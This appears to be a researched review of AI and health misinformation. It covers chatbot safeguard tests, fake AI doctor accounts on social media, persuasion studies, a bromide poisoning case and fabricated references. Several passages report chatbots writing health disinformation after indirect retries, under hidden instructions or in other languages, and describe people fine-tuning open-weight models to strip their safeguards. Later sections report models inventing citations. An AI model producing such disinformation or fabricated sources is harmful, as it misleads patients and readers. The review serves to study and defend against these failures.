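According to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025), Ashley Hopkins, the study's senior researcher, stressed that the results do not reflect how the models normally behave. A spokesperson for Anthropic responded that the company trains Claude to treat medical claims carefully and to turn down people who ask it for false information. Google had no immediate comment, and Meta, xAI and OpenAI did not respond. All five models are now old. ChatGPT's perfect score in November 2025 doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed this problem, because that test used the ordinary ChatGPT site without hidden instructions.

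### Other topics, other languages and newer models

The November 2025 test used six well-known myths, and developers have had years to train their models to refuse them. Models might refuse less often when asked to write about a new rumor, such as one about a local outbreak. There is some evidence that refusal depends on the topic. In December 2023, Llama 2 refused to write that vaccines cause autism, even when asked indirectly, but wrote the sunscreen posts when asked directly.

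Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, used a wider range of claims, from 14 medical specialties. They published in November 2026 but ran the test in February and March 2025, so their results are older than those in the table. Each of seven model setups received 50 direct requests, with up to three indirect attempts after a refusal. The models complied with 36% of the direct requests, and with 86% once indirect attempts were included. By that second measure, DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied in 49 of 50 cases, and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot complied in 35. On direct requests alone, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 24% and the Copilot version with 38%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because some of the claims, such as coffee being bad for the heart, have no settled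 answer, and arguing for one of those is not necessarily disinformation.

The November 2025 requests were also all in English, the language in which safeguards may work best. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B to write articles based on 440 false claims, some of them about health, in eight languages. Both models often complied in English, and they almost never refused in several other languages. For false claims set in Cameroon, GPT-4o complied with 77% of requests in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. Llama complied with more than 97% of requests in Nepali, whichever region the claim came from. But GPT-4o refused more often in Igbo than in most of the other languages. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but a perfect score in English is weak evidence that a chatbot would also refuse in Urdu.

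The November 2025 test used text only, so it did not cover requests for images or video. The companies have since released newer models, including GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran the closest test of newer products. Huo (2026) reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. That is encouraging, but correcting a falsehood that a user asks about is a different task from refusing to write one, and the stories were not about health.

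### Models that anyone can download

All the safeguards described so far depend on a company that controls the model or the product. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A person can then run a copy on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests or close an account. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight, and so is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI cannot reverse the release.

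Filters offer little protection in this setting because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, users of open-weight models can trivially disable them. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, and that people have already modified thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Others share these modified versions, so a deceiver doesn't need the skill to make one.

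Researchers are trying to make open-weight models harder to alter. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this approach looks more promising for complex harms, such as help with building weapons, than for simple ones, such as offensive text. Health disinformation seems closer to the simple kind, because a model that can write a good leaflet about sunscreen needs no secret knowledge to write one claiming that sunscreen causes cancer.

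Open-weight models have benefits; for example, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also points out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Refusals by popular chatbots can therefore still stop a sincere believer or a casual prankster, but they are much less likely to stop an organized seller of fake cures, who can use a modified model instead.

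The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, but someone spreading disinformation may not need a recent model. In September 2023, Llama 2 was writing false cancer posts with invented patients. Copies of it are still in circulation, and safeguards that Meta adds to later models won't affect them.

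## How much AI-made health misinformation is on social media?

Nobody outside the platforms knows what share of the health content people see on social media is both AI-made and false. Investigators have instead counted what they could find. Between July and September 2026, a Spanish fact-checking organization listed more than 1,500 accounts on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube that posted AI-made health content. In July, a British marketing agency reported signs of AI in 40% of the top results for five health searches on TikTok. Both counted AI-made content and checked at most some of it for accuracy.

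### TikTok search results

The marketing agency Hallam opened a new TikTok account so that past viewing would have less influence on the results. Its researchers searched for 25 terms about health, money, education, careers and public information, and collected 1,198 of the top videos. They checked each one for signs of AI and found them in 235, or about 20%.

Health had the highest share, but the share varied widely among the five health terms: 84% for "health tips," 44% for "fitness," 28% for "doctor advice," 24% for "nutrition tips" and 18% for "mental health tips." The widely reported 40% is the average of these five. Without "health tips," the average would be 28.5%, so that figure depends heavily on one very general phrase. People with a specific question, such as whether a vaccine is safe in pregnancy, would use other words and might get quite different results.

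TikTok rejected the findings in a reply quoted in The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’*, objecting that Hallam is a marketing agency with commercial interests and that its results misrepresent what is on TikTok. Hallam does benefit from the publicity, and its report includes advice for brands. But it described its method and named the health terms, so others can repeat the searches. TikTok could produce a better figure from its own data, but the quoted reply did not include one.

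Some press coverage made claims that are not in the study. The Next Web described the 40% as a share of the "most-viewed" health videos, but Hallam used the top search results. According to a Guardian article summarized by Patient Safety Learning (2026), accounts imitating real doctors posted most of the AI videos, but Hallam's report gives no such breakdown.

The AI-made share of search results can also be very different from the AI-made share of what people watch. Suppose 40 of 100 health videos are AI-made, and each of these gets 10,000 views while each of the other 60 gets 100,000. The AI-made videos would then account for about 6% of views. If the view counts were swapped, they would account for 87%. Hallam's engagement figures, which cover all 25 search terms, don't show which case is closer to the truth. The AI videos averaged fewer likes than the others (44,500 against 69,400) but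 slightly more shares (7,856 against 7,221). Many people also see health videos in their feeds without searching, and Hallam did not study feeds.

### Accounts on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

The Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es looked for accounts instead of sampling videos. For *From WellnessMaddie to Seu Augusto and Monk Chen* (2026), they noted AI-made health profiles that appeared in their Instagram feeds, then looked for similar ones among connected accounts. *YouTube's fake doctors* (2026) covers channels in 33 languages, and *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) covers Facebook pages and profiles in English and Spanish.

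| Platform | Accounts | Followers or subscribers | Posts or videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 232 | 81.5 million | Not given |
| Instagram | 250 | 53.7 million | 45,600 |
| YouTube | 1,046 | 23.7 million | 96,400 |

The account numbers are minimums, since the fact-checkers saw more accounts of the same kind on Instagram and YouTube than they listed. The follower totals are harder to interpret. Antipov (2026), in *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела*, points out that the Facebook total doesn't adjust for people who follow several of the accounts, so someone who follows ten fake healers is counted ten times.

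Follower totals can also understate an audience, because platforms recommend videos to people who don't follow the account. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) examines 25 of the Instagram accounts, all of which presented themselves as doctors. They had 3.6 million followers, but their videos had 397 million views. More than 49 million of those views were of one video, in which a "Dr. Huang" claimed that coconut water, olive oil and lemon juice dissolve kidney stones in three days.

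The YouTube channels had almost 1.84 billion views, an average of about 19,000 per video. That total covers each channel's whole history, and the oldest channel dates from 2006, long before AI could generate such videos. Some of the views may therefore come from older, ordinary videos.

Most of the accounts are new, with 77% of the YouTube channels opened after the start of 2025 and 77% of the Instagram profiles opened in the first half of 2026. This suggests rapid growth but probably overstates it, because platforms remove some of these accounts. A list of those still online will therefore contain mostly new ones even if people open them at a constant rate. Some of the listed Instagram profiles had already disappeared a week after the fact-checkers collected their data.

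### Invented doctors, copied doctors and monks

Most of the Instagram characters did not claim to be physicians, so a safeguard that checked only for white coats and stethoscopes would miss most of them. The largest group, with 94 profiles, called themselves "holistic" experts or something similar. Another 82 claimed ancestral wisdom. One of these, Ming San, looks like a Tibetan monk, has 1.2 million followers and recommends putting cabbage in one's socks to relieve pain. Another 61 were wise old people, usually in the countryside, and 13 were religious figures such as nuns and members of the Amish community.

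Maldita.es reports that 36.2% of the 232 Facebook accounts, which would be 84, have videos showing AI-generated doctors. But in the same article it counts only 37 accounts posing as doctors in English and Spanish, so 37 is the safer figure to use.

In January 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified more than two dozen accounts featuring AI-generated doctors or other medical professionals. One, "Dr. Valentine," wore surgical scrubs and made claims about the healing powers of hydrogen peroxide to more than 1.3 million followers.

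Unlike Dr. Valentine, who is invented, deepfakes copy real people. Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice," followed the platform's suggestions for similar accounts, and found 18 accounts with AI-generated doctors in a few hours. Some copied the weight loss doctor Garth Davis or the orthopedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes deepfakes of Professor Taylor-Robinson talking about menopause, which is not his field. The deepfakes used footage of him speaking to a parliamentary committee.

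Cases that come to light through complaints probably overrepresent deepfakes of real doctors, because a doctor who discovers one can complain and warn patients. When the doctor is invented, there is no impersonated person to do this.

An account can also change characters. The Instagram account "Dr. Marlon Campbell" first featured a lemon in a white coat, then a doctor with Asian features, and then an African American doctor promoting supplements. The account had changed its name three times in about six months.

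### How the accounts earn money

These changes make sense for a business testing what sells. Maldita.es' *The coordinated network of 250 AI slop accounts on Instagram* (2026) describes a skin care account that started with videos for parents of newborns. Daniel Fernández-Viagas, a cybersecurity expert who worked on the analysis, thinks the operators try different audiences and use templates to produce new profiles quickly. Most profile descriptions have the same parts: who the expert is, why to trust them, what followers will gain, and a link.

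Of the 250 Instagram profiles, 56% led to dietary supplements, mainly on Amazon. Amazon's affiliate program pays people who send it customers, and the fact-checkers suspect that many of the accounts earn money this way. For example, a character called Felipe told viewers that three weeks of cinnamon, vinegar, lemon and turmeric would save them the cost of insulin or metformin. He then recommended a $39.99 yerba mate product that he said would make the mixture up to ten times stronger. Someone with diabetes who believed him and stopped taking their medication could become seriously ill.

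About 31% of the profiles sold books or digital guides, several of which also seemed to be AI-made. Two of the profiles, a monk called Chen and a friar called Lorenzo, sold theirs for €9.99 each on identical websites with the same review from "María R." Some YouTube channels charge for membership or ask for donations. One channel with more than 1.6 million subscribers charges from €1.99 to €24.99 a month for membership.

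An account can also make money without selling anything to viewers. Most of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found were not openly advertising products. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for videos longer than a minute, and accounts can apply once they have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days. Several of the 18 accounts had far more than 10,000 followers. Their owners could also sell the accounts to scammers or political operators who want a ready-made audience.

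Starting such a business costs little. Antipov reports that a Guardian journalist with no special technical skills built an online supplement shop and 12 AI characters to promote it in one working day, for less than £100. She never opened the shop, so her test does not show whether it would have made money. The total sales made through fake doctors remain unknown.

Larger companies can pay platforms to show their advertisements. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) describes an investigation by Indicator and six partners into a network around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells diet apps and supplements. The journalists found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts, as well as real physicians whose names the network used without permission. Kilo's revenue in 2025 was €404.3 million, but the journalists could not say how much of it came from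 the fake doctors. On November 20, after the journalists sent questions, Kilo said it would suspend sales of five apps and require evidence for medical claims.

Fake experts can also be made without AI. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* reports that more than 3,000 of the ads quoted a "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman," who appeared in at least 40 different photos. Many were AI-generated, but others were stock images or photos the journalists could not trace. Generative AI makes this old technique cheaper and lets sellers make the fake doctor speak.

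### Identifying AI-made content

The easiest evidence to use is a provenance label, a visible or machine-readable mark showing where content came from or that AI made it. Some of the Instagram videos carried Meta's "AI Information" label, and some profiles described themselves as AI influencers. The fact-checkers also used Google's chatbot Gemini to check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's models add to their output. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that Google's tools produced at least part of a video. A video without it may still be AI-made, since it may come from another company's model.

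Without a label, investigators must rely on weaker evidence. Science Feedback used a detection program, Hive Moderation, which generally gave a high likelihood that the speech in the videos was AI-generated. Science Feedback also recognized some of the doctors, and its image searches on profile pictures led to matching accounts on other platforms. People can also look for extra limbs, unreadable text and blurred backgrounds. Hallam's reviewers relied on this kind of inspection and also checked voices, scripts and captions, but Hallam's report gives no error rate. The reviewers could have missed the most realistic AI videos and counted some human-made ones whose makers write in a repetitive style.

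Written posts are harder to classify than videos because a short text has no voice or hands to inspect for signs of AI. The investigations by Hallam and Maldita.es concentrated on videos, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many written health posts come from language models. A person can also post a chatbot's answer under their own name, and the account would not look synthetic.

### How much of it is false?

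Hallam did not check whether the videos were accurate. It treated generated music as a sign of AI, so a dietitian who gave sound advice over an AI-made soundtrack could have counted toward the 40%. The number of false videos in its sample could be well below the number of AI-made ones.

The Spanish fact-checkers found some dangerous claims, but they did not publish a verdict on each of the 96,400 YouTube videos. The closest they came to measuring a rate of misinformation was on Facebook. All 29 of the Spanish-language accounts with AI-generated doctors had posted misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had posted misinformation about cancer, such as the claim that four fruits starve cancer cells. These figures are shares of accounts, so an account that posts one false cure among 200 reasonable tips about sleep counts the same as one that posts only false cures.

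Even one video can be hard to classify. The thumbnail of a YouTube video by "Dr. Richard Ben" claimed that cancer would disappear within 24 hours, but the video was about daily habits to prevent cancer after age 50. It had more than 430,000 views in just under three months. That count doesn't include people who saw only the thumbnail, which contained the worst of the misinformation.

A real medical qualification doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR investigated Vitality Sphere, a network of accounts with millions of followers whose AI-made videos included a cartoon broccoli and the claim that broccoli is the best vegetable for fighting cancer. The accounts credited a surgeon called Kim Bado, a pseudonym used by a real doctor.

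People also make a lot of health misinformation without AI. In a study described in UChicago Medicine's *Health information on TikTok*, nearly 60% of videos from influencers without medical training contained non-factual information, compared with 15% of those from medical professionals. Researchers would have to compare AI-made videos with human-made ones on the same subjects to find out whether AI has made TikTok less accurate. If AI videos mostly replace equally inaccurate human ones, the amount of misinformation may change little even as the AI share rises.

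### How many people see it?

The best exposure figures are for paid ads, because Meta publishes data on how often it shows ads in the European Union. Between June 2025 and June 2026, Meta showed the Kilo-linked ads in the journalists' sample 443 million times in the EU. That averages roughly one showing per resident, though the ads certainly didn't reach everyone and some people must have seen many. Meta publishes no comparable data for the United States, which former employees described as Kilo's main market.

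Outside researchers have much less data on ordinary posts. DeVerna and colleagues argue that exposure to AI-made health claims cannot be measured, because platforms have withdrawn the access researchers once used to study how content spreads. AI companies helped cause this by making users' posts valuable as training data. EU law requires very large platforms to give researchers access, but DeVerna and colleagues say platforms have fallen well short of complying.

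Their argument is about total exposure. Many videos still have public view counts, so anyone can see that a particular false claim has reached a large audience. To calculate a share, researchers would need a random sample of everything the platform showed people, including posts that nobody clicked on. They would then have to decide which items were about health, which were AI-made and which were false. A platform could draw such a sample from its own records.

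Without that sample, it is hard to tell whether a rise in the number of false videos means a rise in exposure. Murphy (2026), in *On TikTok, solid health information outperforms misleading videos*, reports research by medical students in which accurate TikTok health videos got more visibility and engagement than inaccurate ones. In the University of Chicago study, influencers without medical training made lower-quality videos but were more visible overall because they posted so many more. AI tools make it easier to post many videos, so this second result is concerning even if each false video does poorly.

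In a Physicians Foundation survey described in TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026), 31% of physicians said misinformation influenced their patients a great deal, up from 24% a year earlier. When asked for its biggest driver, 48% named social media and only 3% named AI chatbots. These answers don't support TechTarget's conclusion that AI isn't behind the rise, because a patient who learned about a cancer cure from an AI-made doctor on Facebook would count under social media. Physicians often can't tell that AI was involved, because the patient may not know either.

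## Do people believe AI-written health messages, and act on them?

Readers often can't tell AI-written health text from human-written text. In an experiment with an early model, they were almost as good at spotting falsehoods written by the model as those written by people. AI-written messages can change what people say they intend to do, at least for a short time, but there is much less evidence that they change what people do.

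Recognizing that AI wrote a message, believing the message, intending to act on it, and acting on it are separate outcomes, and a result for one doesn't apply to the others. A reader might not notice that a chatbot wrote a post about measles but still recognize that the post is false. A parent might believe an accurate message about the HPV vaccine and plan to book an appointment, but never do so.

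| Outcome | What researchers ask or count | Evidence on AI-written health text |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did a person or an AI write this? | Several experiments, with fairly consistent results |
| Judging truth | Is this message true or false? | Few experiments, including one with a very old model |
| Attitude or intention | How convincing is it? Will you vaccinate your child? | The most experiments, nearly all with helpful messages |
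| Behavior | Did the child get the vaccine? | A few trials of helpful chatbots, and individual cases of harm |

### Spotting AI text and spotting false text

For *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to write true and false tweets on 11 topics, most of them about health. They added real tweets on the same topics, making a pool of 220. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether tweets from this pool were true and whether a person or an AI had written them.

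On authorship they did no better than a coin flip. They tended to assume that a person had written whatever they were reading, so they correctly identified 63% of the human tweets but only 37% of GPT-3's. They did much better on truth:

| Correct answers | Human tweets | GPT-3 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| True tweets | 72% | 84% |
| False tweets | 92% | 89% |

GPT-3's false tweets fooled people 11% of the time, compared with 8% for false tweets written by humans. GPT-3's advantage over human writers was four times as large for true tweets. Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's text was easier to read, and people did judge its true tweets faster, in an average of 21 seconds compared with 29 for human ones. *Generative AI and health misinformation* similarly argues that fluent language makes information seem more valid even when it is inaccurate. If so, fluency should help accurate messages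 as well as false ones.

In the experiment, the researchers matched the tweets by topic, not claim by claim, so the false claims in GPT-3's tweets may have been harder to recognize. The participants also knew that some tweets were false, whereas people scrolling through a feed are not usually looking for errors. Baydili and colleagues warn against concluding from these short texts that AI is more persuasive on all health topics.

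Later studies mostly agree on whether people can detect AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about news text and couldn't reliably tell the output of six language models from human writing. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested health advice, but they used GPT-3.5, which was already old when they published. They took questions about diabetes and back pain from a Reddit forum whose moderators verify its doctors. Each of 252 British adults read three answers, some by a doctor and some by the model, and guessed who had written them.

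About half of the participants had the condition in question or lived with someone who did. Half received training, with marked-up examples of habits such as repeating the question or putting "possible" and "may" in the same sentence. Neither experience nor training made a detectable difference. Each person judged only three answers, so the study could have missed a slight benefit, but a patient forum probably can't rely on its experienced members to recognize AI-written advice. Shulman and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which participants did better than guessing, correctly identifying about 65% of both chatbot and human answers to health questions.

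Since 2023, researchers have paid less attention to whether people judge messages to be true. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* notes that few studies have examined how AI-generated misinformation affects what people think. In one experiment, Lee and Hameleers compared a deepfake video about cancer prevention with false text. Baydili and colleagues report that people who saw the deepfake held more false beliefs afterward than those who read the false text, but only when the analysis adjusted for prior beliefs. The two groups were about equally likely to say they would verify the information.

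### AI-written vaccine messages

Most research on persuasion concerns messages that a health agency might want to send. In a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues, people rated unlabeled vaccination messages from GPT-3 more effective than messages written by the CDC. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), 60 participants found GPT-4's messages about the HPV vaccine more persuasive on some subjects, such as side effects and stigma, and human messages more persuasive on others.

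Agencies can also have a model revise a message that a person has written. In *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, Gullison and Fu (2025) asked ChatGPT to make six existing messages "more interesting" at about the same length. The originals came from sources including the CDC, the WHO and a local health department. ChatGPT's versions had more exclamation points and more urgent phrases, such as "Don't wait!" Without knowing that ChatGPT was involved, respondents saw each original with its revision and rated how much more convincing one was than the other.

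Respondents preferred the ChatGPT revision in four of the six pairs. Across the 138 valid responses, however, the revisions' average lead was only 0.11 points on a scale from −5 to 5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. The order of the messages mattered more: revisions averaged +0.79 when they came first and −1.21 when they came second. They came first in four of the six pairs, which could account for the whole lead. An agency therefore has little reason from this study to expect that a ChatGPT revision will persuade more people, though the revisions did not do clearly worse.

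AI may be more useful to people who aren't professional writers. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) studied members of the public replying to vaccine-skeptical posts. Replies written with AI help came across as more effective, and people who wrote without help found the task more emotionally and mentally demanding. The AI-assisted replies sounded less authentic but largely kept the writers' intended points.

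All these studies asked people to rate messages. Someone can rate a message as excellent without changing their mind, and a parent who already supports vaccination will probably rate most vaccine messages highly.

### From intention to behavior

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, measured parents' intentions to vaccinate their children before and after the experiment, and then asked what they had done. The researchers randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to one of four groups. As far as the parents knew, their children had not had the HPV vaccine. One group saw no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's vaccine information. The other two spent at least three minutes talking with a version of GPT-4o that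 was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One chatbot wrote in its usual style and the other in short, conversational messages.

Before the trial, parents put their likelihood of vaccinating within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. Immediately afterward, the government pages raised intentions by about half a standard deviation compared with no message, which researchers usually consider a medium effect. The usual-style chatbot raised them almost as much, and the conversational one somewhat less. After 45 days, only the government pages still had a detectable effect, and it had shrunk by about two-thirds. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who had seen no message.

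The chatbots' early results may even be slightly too favorable. In each chatbot group, more than 30 parents started the session but left before giving their intentions, compared with about ten in each of the other groups. If the chatbot annoyed some of those who left, the answers from the remaining parents would make it look more persuasive than it was. The researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

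*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite pattern in China. Parents in 90 school classes had access to a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes received only the usual local vaccine promotion. The chatbot retrieved information from a database that public health experts had checked. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% booked or obtained an HPV vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 other parents. However, the share who said they were willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups.

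Before the trial, more than 70% of parents already said they were willing to have their daughters vaccinated, so the chatbot may have mainly helped willing parents take the next step. Its database covered clinic locations and how to make an appointment. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% in the other group. Parents had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them preferred was in short supply. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group received a dose within the two weeks. The other outcomes counted as successes were appointments, some of which the families may not have kept.

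The chatbot group also got a link every four days reminding them to use it. The other parents got no equivalent reminder, so some of the difference could come from the reminders. The trial shows that a carefully checked chatbot with reminders can work better than usual promotion. But Hou and colleagues did not test a human-written leaflet with the same booking advice, so the trial doesn't show that parents responded because an AI wrote the answers.

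Parents' intentions poorly predicted their behavior in both trials. An agency that judged its campaign only by parents' stated plans would have overrated the chatbot in the first trial and missed its benefit in the second.

### Do AI labels change how readers respond?

In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) tested whether naming AI as the source affects how people rate messages against vaping. They used 15 messages from Bloom, an open-source language model, and 15 tweets by people. In the first part of the study, 142 young adults rated all the messages on a five-point scale. Half of the participants saw each message correctly labeled as AI-generated or human-generated.

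Without labels, the AI messages scored 4.31 and the human ones 4.18. With labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21, so the gap narrowed from 0.13 to 0.02. That narrowing was statistically significant, although neither score changed significantly by itself. Labels made no significant difference to how participants ranked the messages from best to worst.

In the second part, 183 adults rated the messages and chose the five best. Among people with average attitudes toward AI, those who saw labels chose fewer AI messages. But among everyone who saw labels, the people most negative about AI gave its messages the highest ratings. Lim and Schmälzle suggest that skeptics may have read the AI messages more closely. Overall, they found a slight bias against labeled AI messages. In a study by Karinshak and colleagues, people also rated vaccination messages labeled as AI-generated lower than messages with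 a CDC label or no label.

A lower rating doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans about a policy before and after they read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of it. The four policies included drug imports and pay for college athletes. Each message had a label saying that an expert AI model or a human policy expert had written it, or had no label.

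The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by an estimated 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Even at the edge of that range, a label would have reduced the message's effect by less than a fifth. Labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. However, the message persuaded older participants about 3 points less when the label named an AI instead of a human expert.

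The messages were about policies rather than health, and the researchers deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views. The label "expert AI model" is also more flattering than the labels most platforms would use. More importantly, Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages, and the vaping messages gave sound advice, so these studies do not show how people respond to a labeled post promoting a false cancer cure. Some of the AI-made health videos on Instagram already carry Meta's label, so a platform could test this on real posts.

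Labels could also reduce trust in accurate messages. Gallegos and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labeled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. A health department that labels its flu advice might lose some trust, while a seller of fake cures could leave the label off. Agencies may still want to label their messages because readers have an interest in knowing who wrote them, and some laws may require it. But labeling a message's origin is a weak substitute for checking whether the message is true.

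### The man with bromide poisoning

In the clearest documented case of harm, a 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he bought the bromide online and kept to the diet for three months before he arrived at an emergency department. His doctors published the case in a medical journal in August 2025.

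The doctors could establish that sodium bromide had poisoned the man, but they had only his account of ChatGPT's role. Without the conversation, they couldn't tell how he had worded his question or whether the answer included a warning. ChatGPT might have recommended bromide as a food, which would be a dangerous falsehood. Or it might have named bromide as a chemical substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and he might have misapplied that to his meals. The AI Incident Database's *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the case under a heading that includes the word "reportedly."

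OpenAI told Live Science for *Diagnostic dilemma* that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and that it was then training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Under its terms, users should not rely on the output as their only source. Newer models may well answer the question better.

One case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often, or whether the man would have made the same mistake after an ordinary web search. Counting published cases wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because doctors often don't know that a patient has used a chatbot. Baydili and colleagues cite a survey of 400 cancer patients and relatives in which 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69% of those users had not told their physicians. DeVerna and colleagues add that someone wrongly reassured by a chatbot may never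 connect a delayed diagnosis with that conversation.

### Does AI authorship add to the harm?

DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Loomba and colleagues in the United Kingdom and the United States as evidence that false vaccine messages make people more hesitant to get vaccinated. They also cite studies linking antivaccine content to lower vaccination rates and more disease during the COVID-19 pandemic.

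But Loomba's experiment appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, and it compared people who saw false messages with people who didn't. To test whether AI authorship increases the harm, researchers would have to compare AI-written and human-written versions of the same false claim. If each version persuaded 5 out of 100 parents to skip a vaccine, the AI-written post would be harmful, but no more harmful than the human one. Spitale's experiment came closest. It found a difference of three percentage points in how often people recognized false tweets, but it didn't measure what people intended to do.

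AI could still add harm without writing more persuasive posts, by increasing the number of people who see false ones. Chatbots can also adapt false posts to different readers, but Baydili and colleagues point out that someone would have to measure readers' reactions to know whether tailored versions persuade more of them. Conversations with chatbots could also add harm. DeVerna and colleagues cite preliminary experiments in which language models convinced people to believe conspiracy theories. A person might also succeed, but could not hold thousands of conversations at once.

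Evidence on how these messages affect behavior will be the hardest to get. Researchers can't ethically give parents false vaccine advice to see whether their children miss shots. They can compare what people saw online with what they did later, but to isolate the effect of AI they would also need to know which posts an AI wrote, and neither readers nor researchers can reliably tell for ordinary text posts.

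## Do the sources that generated health texts cite exist?

When a model writes its references from memory, many of them don't exist. Seifi and Seyfi had three chatbots do this in March 2026, and 28.3% of the references were to publications that do not exist (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Models that search before answering usually invent fewer references, but they still invent some.

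A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist, unlike a real reference with a mistake in it. If a leaflet gives the wrong page number for a real vaccine trial, a reader can still find the trial and see what it showed.

### How a model composes a reference

References follow a strict pattern of authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, and a model's training text contains a huge number of them. When asked for a study of teenage vaping, a model gives high probability to the names of people who publish on vaping, then to title words that suit the subject, and then to a journal that prints such work. Each part fits the parts before it, but nothing in the process ensures that an article with all of them exists.

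Fabricated references usually attach the names of real people and a real journal to a made-up title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder found that fabricated references often combined real authors with fictitious titles. In research by Gravel and colleagues, cited in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, 95% of the references fabricated by an early version of ChatGPT named authors who had published relevant work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched some of the names in apparently fabricated references to real researchers, who had published 69% more than the researchers named in comparable real references. This is probably because the names of researchers who publish more come up more often in training text.

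Models also merge details from real articles into one citation. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbot combined the titles of similar studies and added researchers from related work to the author list. When it gave the wrong journal, the volume and page numbers were often wrong too.

Identifiers are harder for a model to get right. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for an article, and a PubMed number identifies the article's entry in PubMed, the main US index of biomedical research. A model can predict many title words from the subject, but it can't predict an eight-digit number that way. Some of ChatGPT-5's PubMed numbers had a single wrong digit.

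### How to check that a source exists

An employee can check a reference with free databases:

1. Open the DOI or PubMed number and see where it leads.
2. Compare the title and authors on that page with those in the reference.
3. If they don't match, or if there is no identifier, search for the exact title in PubMed, Google Scholar and Crossref, a registry of DOIs. Then search for the authors' names together.
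4. Look through the journal volume and issue that the reference names.
5. Record the date and the result: found, found with errors, not found, or nonexistent.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, used a similar procedure and found that the second step is essential. GPT-4o had attached DOIs to 33 fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. An employee who only clicked the links would have passed all 21. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a classification of citation errors with a category called "identifier hijacking."

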